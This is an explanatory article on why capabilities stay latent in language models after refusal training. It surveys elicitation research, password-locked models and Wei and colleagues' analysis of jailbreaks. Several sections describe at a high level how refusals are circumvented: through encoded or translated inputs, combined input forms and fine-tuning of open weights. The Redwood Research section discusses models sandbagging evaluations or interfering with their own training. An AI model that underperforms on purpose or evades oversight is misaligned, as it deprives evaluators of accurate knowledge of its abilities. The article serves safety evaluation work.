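# Latent capabilities that remain in language models after refusal training

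## How language models gain capabilities and learn to refuse

Large language models produce text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece of it. Developers train them on very large collections of writing, and the resulting models can do some things that they do not want to offer to everyone, such as helping with a cyberattack. Developers usually address this with refusal training, a later stage that teaches a model to decline certain requests. A model that declines may still have the knowledge and skill to comply. Researchers call such a capability latent, meaning that the model does not show it by default but needs little new information to bring it out. Anyone who judges a model's safety by its refusals therefore has to ask whether training removed the capability or only stopped the model from showing it.

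### Pretraining, weights and activations

A language model consists mostly of a long list of numbers, called weights, and a fixed procedure for combining them with an input. Text enters the model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To make a prediction, the model computes many intermediate numbers, called activations, layer by layer. It uses the same weights in every conversation but computes new activations for each text.

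A language model gains most of its capabilities during pretraining. Its weights start out random. The training software feeds the model text, compares its prediction of each next token with the actual token, and adjusts all the weights slightly to make the actual token more probable. It repeats this over trillions of tokens. The model learns chemistry without anyone specifying it as a goal, because weights that encode some chemistry predict a chemistry textbook better than weights that don't. It learns programming, French and law in the same way.

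*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes an open research model from the Allen Institute for AI and releases the data and code for every stage of its development. The pretraining mix holds 5.93 trillion tokens from 3.87 billion documents. Web pages supply 76% of the tokens, academic PDFs about 14% and program code about 7%, and most of the rest is mathematics. The team started from 252.6 billion web documents and cut them to 9.7 billion with automatic filters, including ones for spam, adult sites, language and duplication. Building the base model, the product of this phase, took over 90% of the project's computing. Other open models use more text. For example, *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) describes a corpus of about 27 trillion tokens.

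At the scale of pretraining, developers have only loose control over what a model learns. Rathi and Radford (2026) write in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* that pretraining confers capabilities "essentially indiscriminately". They give the early example of GPT-2, a 2019 model that learned some basic French even though its developers trained it on English documents containing only occasional short runs of French.

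Fine-tuning means continuing to train an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Developers use it to turn a base model, which only continues text, into an assistant that answers questions, and they call the whole series of these steps post-training. The boundary between pretraining and post-training is blurry. Ettinger and colleagues added an intermediate stage of 100 billion tokens that already included instructions and worked reasoning, and the average mathematics score of their 7-billion-weight model rose from 23.5 to 59.8 during that stage.

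### How refusal training works

The simplest method is demonstration. Developers collect harmful requests, pair each with a suitable refusal, mix the pairs into ordinary instruction data and fine-tune the model to imitate the answers. For a request *x* and a target answer *y*, training lowers the quantity

loss = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

which is small when the model gives high probability to each successive token of the target. The formula is the same whether the target is a recipe or a refusal. It makes the words of the refusal more likely and has no term for the knowledge that a full answer would have drawn on. Little data is enough to produce the behaviour: according to *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), a training set with about 5% refusal pairs often suffices for safe responses to about 95% of toxic prompts. Developers cannot simply pile on more, because too much safety tuning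 makes a model refuse harmless requests as well, a problem that *RISA* (2026) notes in its review of these methods.

A second method uses preference data, in which people or another model mark the better of two answers to the same request. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers first train a separate reward model to predict these judgements. The language model then generates answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more frequent. If the raters prefer answers that refuse harmful requests, refusals become more frequent too. OpenAI trained InstructGPT with both demonstrations and this procedure. A later technique, direct preference optimisation, trains the language model directly on the compared pairs, without a separate reward model.

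OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) introduced a newer method, which teaches models the text of safety policies and trains them to reason over it before answering. To produce training examples, a reasoning model receives a request with the relevant policy, then writes out its reasoning and an answer. A second model discards the bad examples. The developers then remove the policy from the requests and fine-tune on the remaining examples, so that the trained model has to recall the policy by itself. Reinforcement learning follows.

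OpenAI used this method to train its o1 and o3 models to refuse forbidden requests. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) explains that the result was brittle because the models decided whether to refuse based on the request's apparent intent, so o3 could refuse one request and grant another for the same information. For GPT-5, OpenAI's training judged the answer's safety rather than the request's intent. A grader gives each answer a safety score *s* and a helpfulness score *h*, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is their product, *r = h × s*. A clearly unsafe answer gets no reward however helpful it is, and a safe partial answer can get a substantial one. Yuan and colleagues compared two models that differed only in which training they received, using roughly 9,000 safety-related prompts sampled from ChatGPT traffic. The new training made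 answers safer when a request had both legitimate and harmful uses, and did about as well as refusal training when the request was openly malicious.

All of this uses far less data than pretraining. In the data for the version of Olmo 3 that answers without a long reasoning trace, safety prompts, drawn from three collections, make up 110,295 of 2,152,112 fine-tuning prompts (about 5%) and 26,671 of 259,922 preference prompts (about 10%). The pretraining mix has about 35,000 documents for every safety prompt in the fine-tuning set. This ratio is only a rough guide, because prompts and documents are different units and the large commercial developers do not publish comparable counts. A small set of safety prompts can still have broad coverage, since a model can generalize beyond its training examples, but how far it does so has to be tested.

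### Routes to a capability

A route is a way of reaching a capability, and there are three kinds. The first changes the input, since a model may refuse a question in some wordings, languages or formats and answer it in others. The second changes the model's internal activations while it runs, which requires the right access but leaves the weights unchanged. The third changes the weights themselves, usually by further fine-tuning.

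Which of these routes a person can use depends on their access to the model. Many companies keep their models' weights on their own servers (known as closed weights) and let customers send text in and get text back. These customers can change only the input, unless the company also sells fine-tuning, which lets them change the weights under its supervision. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023), a much-cited early analysis of why safety training fails, assumes the more limited access, in which a person uses a chat interface and cannot see the weights or the training data.

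Other developers publish the weights for anyone to download. Anyone with a copy can use all three kinds of route without a company monitoring them, and the developer cannot recall the copy. Ettinger and colleagues distinguish these open-weight releases from fully open ones, which also include the training data, the code and the intermediate versions. This extra material matters less for the routes than the weights do.

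### The argument in premises

The case against relying on refusals can now be set out in four steps.

1. Pretraining gives the model the capability.
2. Refusal training changes when the model shows the capability and leaves most of what produces it in place.
3. The capability works over more routes than refusal training covers.
4. Closing the routes found so far therefore does not show that none remains.

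Assurance therefore requires either removing the capability or maintaining safeguards that keep pace with it. Wei and colleagues call the second requirement safety-capability parity, meaning that safety mechanisms should be as sophisticated as the model they protect.

Support for premise 1 comes from measurements of how little a pretrained model needs to perform well. In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) define a task's complexity for a given model as the length of the shortest program that gets the model to a chosen score. The program may contain examples, instructions or small changes to the weights. No one can compute the true minimum, so they reported the shortest programs they found. On grade-school mathematics, the pretrained models they tested scored between 2.6% and 29.6% unaided. A program of 4,358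 bits, or about 545 bytes, brought the 32-billion-weight Olmo 3 to 72.2%. A program that small cannot contain much arithmetic, so most of the competence must have been in the weights already.

Their other results are less tidy. One smaller pretrained model, SmolLM3, reached its best mathematics score only with a program of about 6 gigabytes, whereas after post-training its score hardly depended on program size beyond about a kilobyte. Pretraining had put the performance within reach and post-training had made it cheap to get at. (The post-training data included practice material for the same test, which may explain part of the effect.)

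*Continually self-improving AI* (2026) makes the stronger claim that no amount of post-training can elicit a capability that pretraining never supplied. This is hard to establish from benchmark scores. Scores for the 32-billion-weight Olmo 3.1 Instruct on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 12.7 to 35.2 to 67.8 over its three post-training stages, and the model may have learned something new during them. The argument here requires only that the capability came from something other than refusal training, which could include later training in mathematics or coding.

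On premise 2, Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026) judge in *Position*, based on earlier experiments, that training on demonstrations and preference data mainly suppresses capabilities, making them hard to observe, rather than removing them. A small comparison in *Olmo 3* is consistent with this. Adding safety data to a basic fine-tuning mix raised the score on a broad knowledge test from 50.0 to 51.7. A coding score fell from 23.2 to 14.0, but adding instruction-following data lowered it almost as much. However, these tests measure general ability, so an intact score does not prove that a model still has the knowledge needed for the answers it refuses to give.

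Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) provide more direct evidence in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*. They applied deliberative alignment to small models of between 0.5 and 14 billion weights, and the trained models still gave some unsafe answers. Each trained model and the version it started from assigned more similar probabilities to the tokens of unsafe answers than to those of safe ones, which suggests that the unsafe answers came from behaviour the original model already had. The trained models often gave a safe answer when asked again, so the training had changed the odds of two behaviours that were both still available. The experiment does not show whether this holds for the largest models.

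Premise 3 rests on Wei and colleagues' observation that pretraining uses a larger and more varied dataset than safety training does. They inferred that models would have capabilities in areas where they had not been trained to refuse, and called this failure mismatched generalization. They found that GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, both leading models in 2023, still gave answers they were trained to withhold to all 32 requests taken from the developers' own safety tests when the requests were put in forms that safety training had not covered. Both models have long been superseded, so the result is little evidence of how often current models refuse. It is more relevant to premise 4, because the developers had already updated these models against the weaknesses they knew of.

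That last premise is easy to overstate. A long and varied search that finds no new route to a capability does give some reason for confidence that none remains, and more reason the harder people have looked. But testers cannot try every possible input, and downloaded weights can be modified in endless ways. Testers can report which routes they tried, but to conclude that no route exists they need some further reason, such as evidence that the capability is gone.

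Defenders of current practice argue that refusals can be made to generalise, for instance by teaching a model the reasons for a policy so that it applies them to requests unlike any in its training. They also argue that the capability remaining after refusal training may be degraded. Wei and colleagues left this possibility open, since they did not score the answers for quality and noted only that many seemed informative and accurate. Finally, defenders argue that safeguards outside the model may be enough, such as separate classifiers that a company runs on a hosted model's inputs and outputs, although a person running downloaded weights can leave the classifiers off.

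## What it means for a capability to be latent

Three language models could all score zero on an exam in one branch of chemistry for different reasons. The first refuses every question because its developers trained it to. The second never saw any text on the subject. The third learned the subject during pretraining, and its developers later trained the knowledge away. The score does not show which of them could pass after a small adjustment.

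Reading the answers helps only a little, because a model can refuse to discuss a subject it knows nothing about or give a wrong answer in a field it has learned well. To tell the three models apart, researchers have to measure how much help each one needs before it passes. If the first passes after training on a single worked answer, most of the chemistry must already have been in its weights, since one answer cannot contain a whole field. If the second needs a textbook's worth of examples, it learned the chemistry from them. The third could turn out like either, which is why researchers use the speed of relearning to check whether unlearning has worked.

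Cognitive scientists similarly distinguish between having an ability (competence) and using it in a particular situation (performance). Someone who speaks two languages is still competent in both on a day when they use only one. *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities* (Park, Okawa and colleagues, 2024) applies this distinction to small image generators. The researchers trained the generators on pictures of large red, large blue and small red circles, then asked for small blue ones, which were not in the training data. Partway through training, ordinary prompts still produced the wrong picture, but changing the generator's internal activations produced the right one, so the ability was present well before prompts could elicit it. The researchers suspect that the same happens in large generative models, though their evidence comes from simple 32-by-32-pixel pictures.

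### Eliciting and teaching

Fine-tuning can improve a model's score by eliciting a latent capability, which the model already has, or by teaching it a new one. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, point out that the usual measurements do not separate these cases, because in both the model can start from the same score and improve with more data. The difference matters for safety because people with few resources may be able to elicit a latent capability, whereas teaching a new one takes more information, and the amount is easier to predict.

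The type of training does not settle the matter either. Many researchers describe training on demonstrations as imitation and reinforcement learning as discovery, so a gain from reinforcement learning can look like a new capability. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, argue that this is often a mistake. Reinforcement learning on language models usually includes a penalty for moving too far from the original model. With that penalty, the best achievable result satisfies

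log [q(a) / q(b)] = log [p₀(a) / p₀(b)] + [R(a) − R(b)] / β

Here *a* and *b* are two possible answers to the same request, p₀ and q are an answer's probabilities before and after training, R is its reward, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the correct answer starts 1,000 times less likely than a wrong one, correct answers earn a reward of 1 and wrong ones 0, and β is 0.1. The left-hand side starts at −6.9 and training adds 10, so the correct answer ends up about 22 times more likely than the wrong one. If these are the only two answers, accuracy rises from 0.1% to about 96%, even though the model could already produce the correct answer before training. Li and Liu therefore treat repeated sampling as the key evidence. If the original model sometimes gives the right answer over many tries, training has probably made an existing behaviour more frequent. They accept that reinforcement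 learning can help create capabilities when developers combine it with search, tools or new information.

The formula also applies when the reward favours refusals. Training then lowers the odds of a full answer by a finite amount, so an answer that had some probability before training still has some afterwards. Real training only approximates this ideal result, but the result is consistent with Pathmanathan and Huang's finding that deliberative alignment shifted the odds between safe and unsafe answers and left both available.

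### Excess description length

Donoway and colleagues propose a way to measure how much a model had to learn from its training examples, based on a link between prediction and compression. A model's loss on an example, which fine-tuning lowers, is also the length of the shortest code for the correct answer, if the code is based on the model's predictions. The higher the probability the model assigns to an answer, the fewer bits are needed to encode it.

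Suppose Alice and Bob have identical copies of a model. Alice has a set of questions with their answers, and Bob has only the questions. Alice sends the first answer in a code based on the model's predictions, and both train their copies on it. They repeat this for each remaining answer, using the updated model each time. The codes get shorter as the model improves. At the end, Bob has the same trained model as Alice, and the total length of her messages measures the information in the answers, relative to that model and that way of training it.

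Part of this total is information that even the finished model cannot predict. Subtracting it leaves the excess description length, or EDL:

EDL = Σᵢ₌₁ⁿ ℓ(θᵢ₋₁; xᵢ, yᵢ) − n · L_test(θ*)

The symbols have these meanings:

- *n* is the number of training examples, and xᵢ and yᵢ are the question and correct answer in example *i*.
- θ₀ stands for the weights before fine-tuning, and θᵢ₋₁ for the weights after training on the first *i* − 1 examples. The model has therefore not yet learned from example *i* when it predicts the answer.
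- ℓ(θ; x, y) is the loss, −log p_θ(y | x), where p_θ(y | x) is the probability that the model with weights θ gives to answer *y* on question *x*.
- θ* stands for the weights at the end of training, which may include further passes over the same examples. The sum counts only the first pass.
- L_test(θ*) is the finished model's average loss on new examples of the same kind.

With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Dividing by 0.693, the natural logarithm of 2, converts nats to bits.

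A hypothetical case with ten examples shows what the measure adds. Two models both start with a loss of 2.0 nats, giving the correct answer a probability of about 14%, and finish with a test loss of 0.2, or about 82%. Model A's loss drops to 0.2 right after the first example, while model B's falls evenly.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on example 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Losses on examples 2 to 10 | 0.2 each | 1.8, 1.6, 1.4 … 0.2 |
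| Sum of the losses | 3.8 | 11.0 |
| Ten times the final test loss | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| EDL | 1.8 nats (2.6 bits) | 9.0 nats (13.0 bits) |

Testing the models only before and after training would show the same improvement in both. Model B took in five times as much information to improve that much, so only model B had much to learn.

The two models also differ in how EDL per example changes as the training set grows. After five examples, model A would already have its full 1.8 nats, or 0.36 per example. The later examples add nothing, so the average falls to 0.18 by ten examples. Model B's test loss after five examples would be about 1.0, so its EDL would be 8.0 − 5.0 = 3.0 nats, or 0.6 per example. By ten examples, its average rises to 0.9. Donoway and colleagues take a steadily falling average as a sign of elicitation and an average that rises at first as a sign of teaching. They explain the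 rise with a simplified task in which the model has to see each of several separate concepts at least once. Until it has seen most of them, further examples keep improving its predictions on new questions. After that, they mostly repeat what it knows. In this task, the average peaks when there are about 1.8 times as many examples as concepts.

A single example can be enough if the model only has to identify which of its existing skills the task requires. A model asked what 2 + 2 is could reasonably reply "4", "a simple addition problem" or "2 × 2", and one example can show which kind of reply is wanted without teaching arithmetic. If a task has eight equally likely interpretations and each leads to a different answer, one example identifies the right one and so provides 3 bits of information.

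Random labels provide a check on the measure. A model may memorise them, but its losses on examples it hasn't seen stay at chance level, so the two terms cancel and the EDL is about zero however long the training runs. Training that produces no general improvement therefore doesn't count towards the EDL.

This method is less reliable when a task involves both knowledge and presentation. Models quickly learn how an answer is laid out, and this early learning has little to do with the capability. Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the words that carry the answer. The problem would especially affect the refusing chemistry model, because its first losses would partly reflect the low probability it assigns to answering instead of refusing.

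The drop in average loss also depends on which questions are in the test. A rule that lowers the loss by Δ on a fraction π of the questions lowers the average by only π × Δ. If 1% of a test concerns a dangerous subject and training lowers the loss by 3 bits on each of those questions, the average falls by 0.03 bits. An evaluator worried about one subject should therefore measure it separately.

### How little information elicitation takes

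Experimenters can also limit how much information training can store. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (NeurIPS 2025) did this by training only a few randomly chosen parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) and freezing the rest. Training 10 to 100 parameters recovered up to half of the performance gap between the pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned version, and training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%. A logistic (S-shaped) curve fitted the relation between the number of trained parameters and the share recovered. The pattern held across model families, sizes and types of task, and in reasoning models.

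*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) reports results for a version of Qwen2.5, an open-weight model family, with 7 billion weights. The model initially solved 76% of a set of school word problems. Reinforcement learning raised this to 91% by training 13 parameters, which take up 26 bytes, and to 95% by training 120. On six mathematics tests, most of them harder, training 196 parameters raised the average score from 40.3 to 53.2, compared with 55.2 from training all the weights.

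These 26 bytes are far fewer than the 545 that Vergara-Browne and colleagues needed for Olmo 3 on the same kind of problem. However, the Qwen model had already been through instruction training and could solve three-quarters of the problems at the start. A small update can also take a lot of training to find, as these 26 bytes took three passes over thousands of problems.

Morris and colleagues suggest that the knowledge was already in the weights and that training changed only the style, for instance by making the answers longer. They also note that Qwen's pretraining data may have included similar problems. Llama models needed roughly ten times as many trained parameters to reach the same performance, so the figure of 13 parameters depends as much on the Qwen model as on mathematics. Their results cover only mathematics.

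Neither experiment alone shows that needing few parameters is a sign of elicitation, because neither includes a task the model clearly had to be taught. Donoway and colleagues describe companion experiments that compare capabilities the models already had with ones they lacked, using arithmetic and reasoning tasks. The models included versions of Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 with 1 to 14 billion weights. As the training set grew, the EDL per token fell steadily for existing capabilities but rose at first for missing ones. Shuffling the answers brought the EDL close to zero, as the theory predicts.

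The most informative of these experiments varied what the model knew beforehand. The researchers taught a model a skill, such as multiplication written with the usual symbols, and then trained it on a task that required the skill. Teaching the skill first cut the information needed for the task by a factor of roughly 10 to 100, and the pattern changed from one typical of teaching to one typical of elicitation. Because the researchers had supplied the prior knowledge themselves, they could attribute the change to it.

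The companion experiments also limited the number of trained parameters. Performance began to suffer at around 0.01 to 0.1 bits of EDL per trained parameter for capabilities the models already had, but only above about 1 bit per parameter for newly taught ones. Teaching requires storing much more information, so a small set of trained parameters still constrains it more tightly.

*Bits That Count*, presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026, applies the same measure to arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions, instruction following and multi-step reasoning. It reports that when a model already had a capability, a few bits, often from a single example, could unlock much of its best performance. Teaching a model a new capability to a comparable level took orders of magnitude more information. These findings overlap with the companion experiments that Donoway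 and colleagues describe, so it is safer to treat the two accounts as one body of evidence.

All this work concerns ordinary tasks that models perform badly by default. It supports the idea that a large gain in performance can require very little information. Whether a refused capability is equally easy to recover depends on what refusal training does inside the model.

### Models with deliberately hidden capabilities

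For most models, nobody knows everything that training could bring out, so nobody can tell how much an elicitation method has missed. Researchers get around this by hiding a capability in a model themselves. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues trained models to show certain capabilities only when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. The score with the password shows what the model can do, and researchers judge an elicitation method by how close it gets to that score without the password.

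In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) compared several methods for recovering hidden capabilities from models like these. They also built a version that hides the capability more thoroughly through circuit-breaking, a type of training that disrupts a model's internal activations when it processes chosen material. On multiple-choice questions, prompting recovered the hidden capability in both kinds of model, but steering, which changes the activations while the model runs, did not. On a programming task, only fine-tuning recovered the capability in the circuit-broken version. Combining methods seemed to help, and they recommend fine-tuning whenever an evaluator has the necessary access.

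An evaluator who relied on prompts in the programming test would have wrongly reported that the model lacked the capability. The same evaluator would have been right about the multiple-choice test, so a method's success on one kind of task is weak evidence that it works on another. Outside testers who can only send text to a model cannot use the method that worked best, which limits what they can measure.

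### How much training counts as a little

The term "latent" is useful only if it limits how much training can be used to bring a capability out. Otherwise every capability would be latent, because a developer with enough data could teach a large model almost any subject. Similarly, a language model could in principle produce almost any text, because it gives at least a tiny probability to a vast range of texts. Li and Liu therefore count only what a model can practically produce with limited sampling, search and training, which they call its accessible support.

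Some behaviours appear reliably in ordinary use. Others are rare but turn up over many attempts. A third group depends on a long series of unlikely steps, such as a multi-stage plan, that repeated sampling rarely completes. Training that makes behaviours in the first two groups more reliable is elicitation. Li and Liu concede that the boundary has no unique measure, since it changes with the original model, the sampling method, how answers are judged and the computing budget.

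A claim that a capability is latent should therefore specify a budget for recovering it. The budget can be based on the resources of a particular kind of person or group, such as a lone hobbyist or a well-funded team, or on a comparison with a similar model that never had the capability, such as one pretrained on data without the subject. Suppose the comparison model needs 20,000 examples to learn the capability. A refusing model that recovers it after 20 examples clearly kept something, while one that also needs 20,000 kept nothing of practical use.

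The two budgets can lead to different conclusions. Restoring the capability in a refusing model might cost a hundredth as much as teaching it to an untaught one and still be too expensive for a hobbyist. In a small and simple field, teaching the untaught model might also be cheap, so removing the capability would protect very little. Comparing the two models' costs shows whether a capability remains, and the first kind of budget shows whether that matters for a given threat.

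Researchers using EDL still have to choose where elicitation ends and teaching begins. In the companion experiments, the capacity thresholds for the two were about a hundred times apart, so clear cases are easy to sort. But Donoway and colleagues have no theory to explain where the thresholds lie, and a model with partial knowledge of a subject could fall anywhere in between. EDL also measures information but not the computation required, which can be the larger obstacle when little information is needed.

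### Latent knowledge and related skills

A model can learn a task quickly because it already has the capability or because it has related ones. Someone who knows Spanish and Italian will learn Portuguese quickly even if they didn't already know it. The multiplication experiment has the same ambiguity. After learning to multiply, the model needed little information for the new task, but it may have had only the underlying skill and not the capability to do the task itself. Donoway and colleagues count this as elicitation because, in their account, a model that already knows a task's components only needs to learn to use them.

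That is reasonable for judging a model's danger, because a person who wants a harmful answer won't care whether the model remembered it or worked it out from related knowledge. It is a problem for the second premise of the argument against relying on refusals, which holds that refusal training leaves most of what produces a capability in place. If the premise is true, recovery should be fast, but a model with strong general chemistry might also recover quickly if training had destroyed its knowledge of one branch. The comparison model therefore has to match the refusing model in general ability and lack only the specific subject. If it were weaker overall, the refusing model would seem to have kept more than it had.

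Related skills are a less convincing explanation when a task depends on arbitrary facts. A model can't work out the date of an obscure treaty from general skill in history. If it starts giving such dates correctly after a few examples that do not contain them, it must have stored them earlier. Related skills are much harder to rule out as an explanation for procedures and reasoning, where a capable model can often work out the missing steps.

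EDL cannot distinguish between these explanations because it measures how much predictions improve, not how the model improves them. Two models with the same EDL may have reached their answers in different ways. Donoway and colleagues make this point and add that their analysis covers only supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from correct answers. They have not yet extended it to reinforcement learning or preference training.

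### When elicitation fails

If a small amount of training brings out a capability, the model was close to having it. If training fails to bring it out, the capability may be missing or the method may have been poor. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* calls for careful elicitation for this reason, since weak attempts lead evaluators to underestimate what a model can do. In the experiment by Morris and colleagues, supervised training with 13 parameters reached only 83%, compared with 91% for reinforcement learning, so an evaluator who tried only supervised training would have missed about half of the gain. EDL has the same limitation, because it measures the information absorbed with one training method, and a better method might have needed less.

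*When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, by the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, examines when a failed attempt to elicit a capability should be reassuring. It distinguishes elicitation meant to estimate what people could get out of a model from elicitation meant to estimate what the model might do by itself once it is in use.

For the first purpose, the evaluator must show that the testers are at least as capable as the people they stand in for. Redwood Research gives the example of 100 full-time contractors, who are probably more numerous and probably more skilled than the lone terrorists likely to try the same thing. This reasoning works best while the model stays on the company's servers, because the company can repeat the tests as elicitation methods improve. Once the weights are public, the testers have to stand in for everyone who might ever work on the model,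 including people using methods that do not exist yet. Redwood Research doubts that a developer can assemble testers who match the whole research community. Failed elicitation therefore gives less assurance for an open-weight model than for a hosted one.

The second purpose has to allow for models that perform below their ability, including deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging. Fine-tuning should often correct this, because training penalises poor answers and "do not underperform" is a simple rule to learn. But Redwood Research lists several ways in which it could fail:

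- Good demonstrations are expensive, and the evaluator may have too few.
- The model may do better with strategies that no person would demonstrate. In one set of research tasks, AI agents checked their score about eight times as often as human participants did, so training them to imitate people could have made them worse.
- Human graders may be unable to recognise the best answers, in which case the training does not reward them.
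- The model may underperform on very few tasks. If an evaluator trains on five tasks and tests on five others, a model that holds back on only one of the test tasks may never receive training that corrects it.
- In reinforcement learning, a model could avoid trying the strategies that would reveal what it can do, so training would never reinforce them.

Some of these problems involve a scheming model, but the first three could occur with a model that has no strategy. They also apply to refusals. A tester with poor examples could fail to restore a refused capability and wrongly conclude that the refusal training had removed it.

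Models with deliberately hidden capabilities offer a partial check, because an evaluator can see whether a method recovers a capability that is known to be there. Redwood Research sees three limits to such tests. First, underperformance that researchers build in may respond differently to training than underperformance that arises by itself, though tests on even a few models that underperform in different ways could greatly reduce this concern. Second, a model might sandbag the test itself, for instance by interfering with its own training. To find out whether it can, an evaluator would first have to elicit that ability, which is the original problem again. Third, researchers can only hide a capability they have already observed, so the test has no known score to recover for abilities that nobody has managed to bring out.

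A failed attempt to elicit a capability is stronger evidence that it is absent if the same method, with the same budget, has recovered a hidden capability of the same kind from a similar model. If the evaluator also uses the method on both the refusing model and a model that was never taught the capability, and the two need about the same amount of training to show it, the evaluator has a positive reason to think the capability is gone.

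## Why refusals cover fewer inputs than capabilities do

The third premise of the argument against relying on refusals is that a capability can be reached in more ways than refusal training covers. This would be true of inputs if a model's knowledge of a subject carried over between languages, styles and formats more easily than its refusals did.

### Two explanations from 2023

Wei and colleagues traced the failures of safety training to two causes, one of which they called competing objectives. Developers train the same model to predict text, follow instructions and be safe. These goals usually agree, but they conflict on some requests, where a refusal would be safe but would do badly at predicting text and following instructions.

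The conflict is already there in the quantity that OpenAI maximised when it trained InstructGPT, which has roughly this form:

objective = reward from raters − β × (change from the earlier model) + γ × (skill at predicting pretraining text)

The numbers β and γ set how much the second and third terms count. Safety enters only through the raters' reward. A refusal that raters like can still lower the total if it takes the model too far from its earlier behaviour. A larger model or dataset does not change the formula, so Wei and colleagues concluded that scale would not remove the conflict. They suggested that developers might have to bring human values into pretraining.

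To test this explanation, they wrote two kinds of input that created such a conflict. GPT-4 answered 22% of 32 harmful requests put in the first form and 25% in the second. When they reworded the inputs to remove the conflict but kept the rest similar, GPT-4 answered 6% and none, respectively.

The other cause is mismatched generalization, which can occur without a conflict between goals. The model understands a request well enough to answer it but does not refuse, because the request is too unlike the examples in the safety data. In 2023, encoded text and other unusual inputs got past the refusals of the leading models in this way.

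GPT-4 answered one of the 32 requests in their ordinary wording, and Claude v1.3 answered none. On 317 further requests, which Wei and colleagues had not looked at while designing their tests, GPT-4 answered 96% in at least one altered form and Claude v1.3 answered 99%. The models had the same knowledge in both cases, so the difference came from which wordings they refused.

Anthropic apparently trained Claude v1.3 against one well-known family of inputs designed to get around refusals. The model then refused every harmful request in that family, but it also refused a harmless question put in the same way. Inputs from other families still got it to answer harmful requests.

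Wei and colleagues acknowledged a weakness in this explanation. They could not inspect the models or their training data, so they had to infer which inputs the safety data left out. An input that gets past refusals might be missing from that data, or it might appear there too rarely to matter.

### Counting the gap

Suppose there are 100 kinds of input, and a capability works on 80 of them. Refusals cover 55 of those 80, which leaves a gap of 25. The developer patches five of the uncovered kinds, which reduces the gap to 20. If the capability then works on ten more kinds in a stronger model, and refusals still cover the same 60, the gap grows to 30, which is larger than before the patch.

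| | Capability works on | Refusals cover | Gap | Gap as a share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 80 | 55 | 25 | 31% |
| After patching five kinds | 80 | 60 | 20 | 25% |
| Stronger model, no new refusals | 90 | 60 | 30 | 33% |
| Stronger model, refusals reach 8 of the 10 new kinds | 90 | 68 | 22 | 24% |
| Stronger model, refusals reach all 10 and 5 older ones | 90 | 75 | 15 | 17% |

The gap widens only when the capability gains more kinds of input than refusals do. Scale alone can cause this, as Wei and colleagues argued. In the fourth row, the gap has grown from 20 kinds to 22, although its share has fallen slightly. Someone who can try many inputs cares about the number of kinds in the gap. A company that wants to know how often ordinary users get a harmful answer needs a different figure, which depends on how common each kind of input is.

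Wei and colleagues compared two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and the stronger GPT-4. In the five forms that worked best on GPT-3.5 Turbo, that model answered between 69% and 97% of the 32 requests, while GPT-4 answered between 22% and 75%, so refusals had improved there. But GPT-4 could also understand some complicated inputs that only confused GPT-3.5 Turbo, and it answered some of them. Each model answered at least one form of every request.

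This comparison shows that a model can learn to read a new kind of input without becoming equally reliable at refusing harmful requests written that way. It doesn't isolate the effect of scale, because the two models also differed in their safety training. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 responded to requests for forbidden content 82% less often than GPT-3.5.

Real inputs are also harder to count than those in the example because people can combine them. Twenty kinds of input make 190 pairs, so a developer who patches combinations one by one has a very long list to work through. Wei and colleagues found combinations more effective than single changes at getting past refusals.

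Wei and colleagues called for safety-capability parity, under which refusals would extend to a new kind of input whenever the model's capabilities did. The proposal rests on the idea that a safeguard has to understand an input to recognise the harm in it. A weaker model that checks requests will miss a harmful one that it cannot read, and so will a person who labels training examples. Wei and colleagues expected this problem to grow as models learned to read and write in forms that their overseers could not follow.

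### Current models and other languages

Current models refuse plain requests so reliably that many older tests no longer distinguish between them. OpenAI introduced harder tests built from difficult real conversations because, according to its safety report for GPT-5.6, the earlier standard tests had become relatively saturated. In July 2026 Anthropic reported that Opus 5 still responded harmlessly to single harmful requests at a high rate and rarely refused harmless ones. In longer conversations it did about as well as its predecessor, Opus 4.8, though its answers were sometimes more detailed than Anthropic wanted.

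These results mostly concern requests in familiar forms, so they are little help in estimating the size of the gap. *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8* (2026) ranks seven leading models separately on ordinary safety benchmarks, adversarial tests and multilingual tests. Separate rankings are useful because a model can do well on ordinary benchmarks even if its refusals don't extend to adversarial or multilingual inputs.

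Translation is a good test of how far refusals extend because it keeps the meaning of a request and changes almost everything else. In *Minionese*, Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026) paired each of 385 harmful requests with a harmless one of the same structure and length. They put the pairs into 18 languages, with a plain translation and three altered versions in each, for a total of 55,440 prompts. They sorted the languages into four tiers by how much training data exists for them. The first tier includes English and Chinese, the second Arabic and Japanese, the third Hindi and Turkish, and the fourth Zulu and Guaraní.

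The table covers tests of three open-weight models with 7 to 8 billion parameters each. It gives the share of combinations of language and version in which each model mostly refused.

| | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 80% | 75% | 31% |
| Qwen2.5 | 80% | 88% | 50% |
| Aya Expanse | 75% | 75% | 31% |

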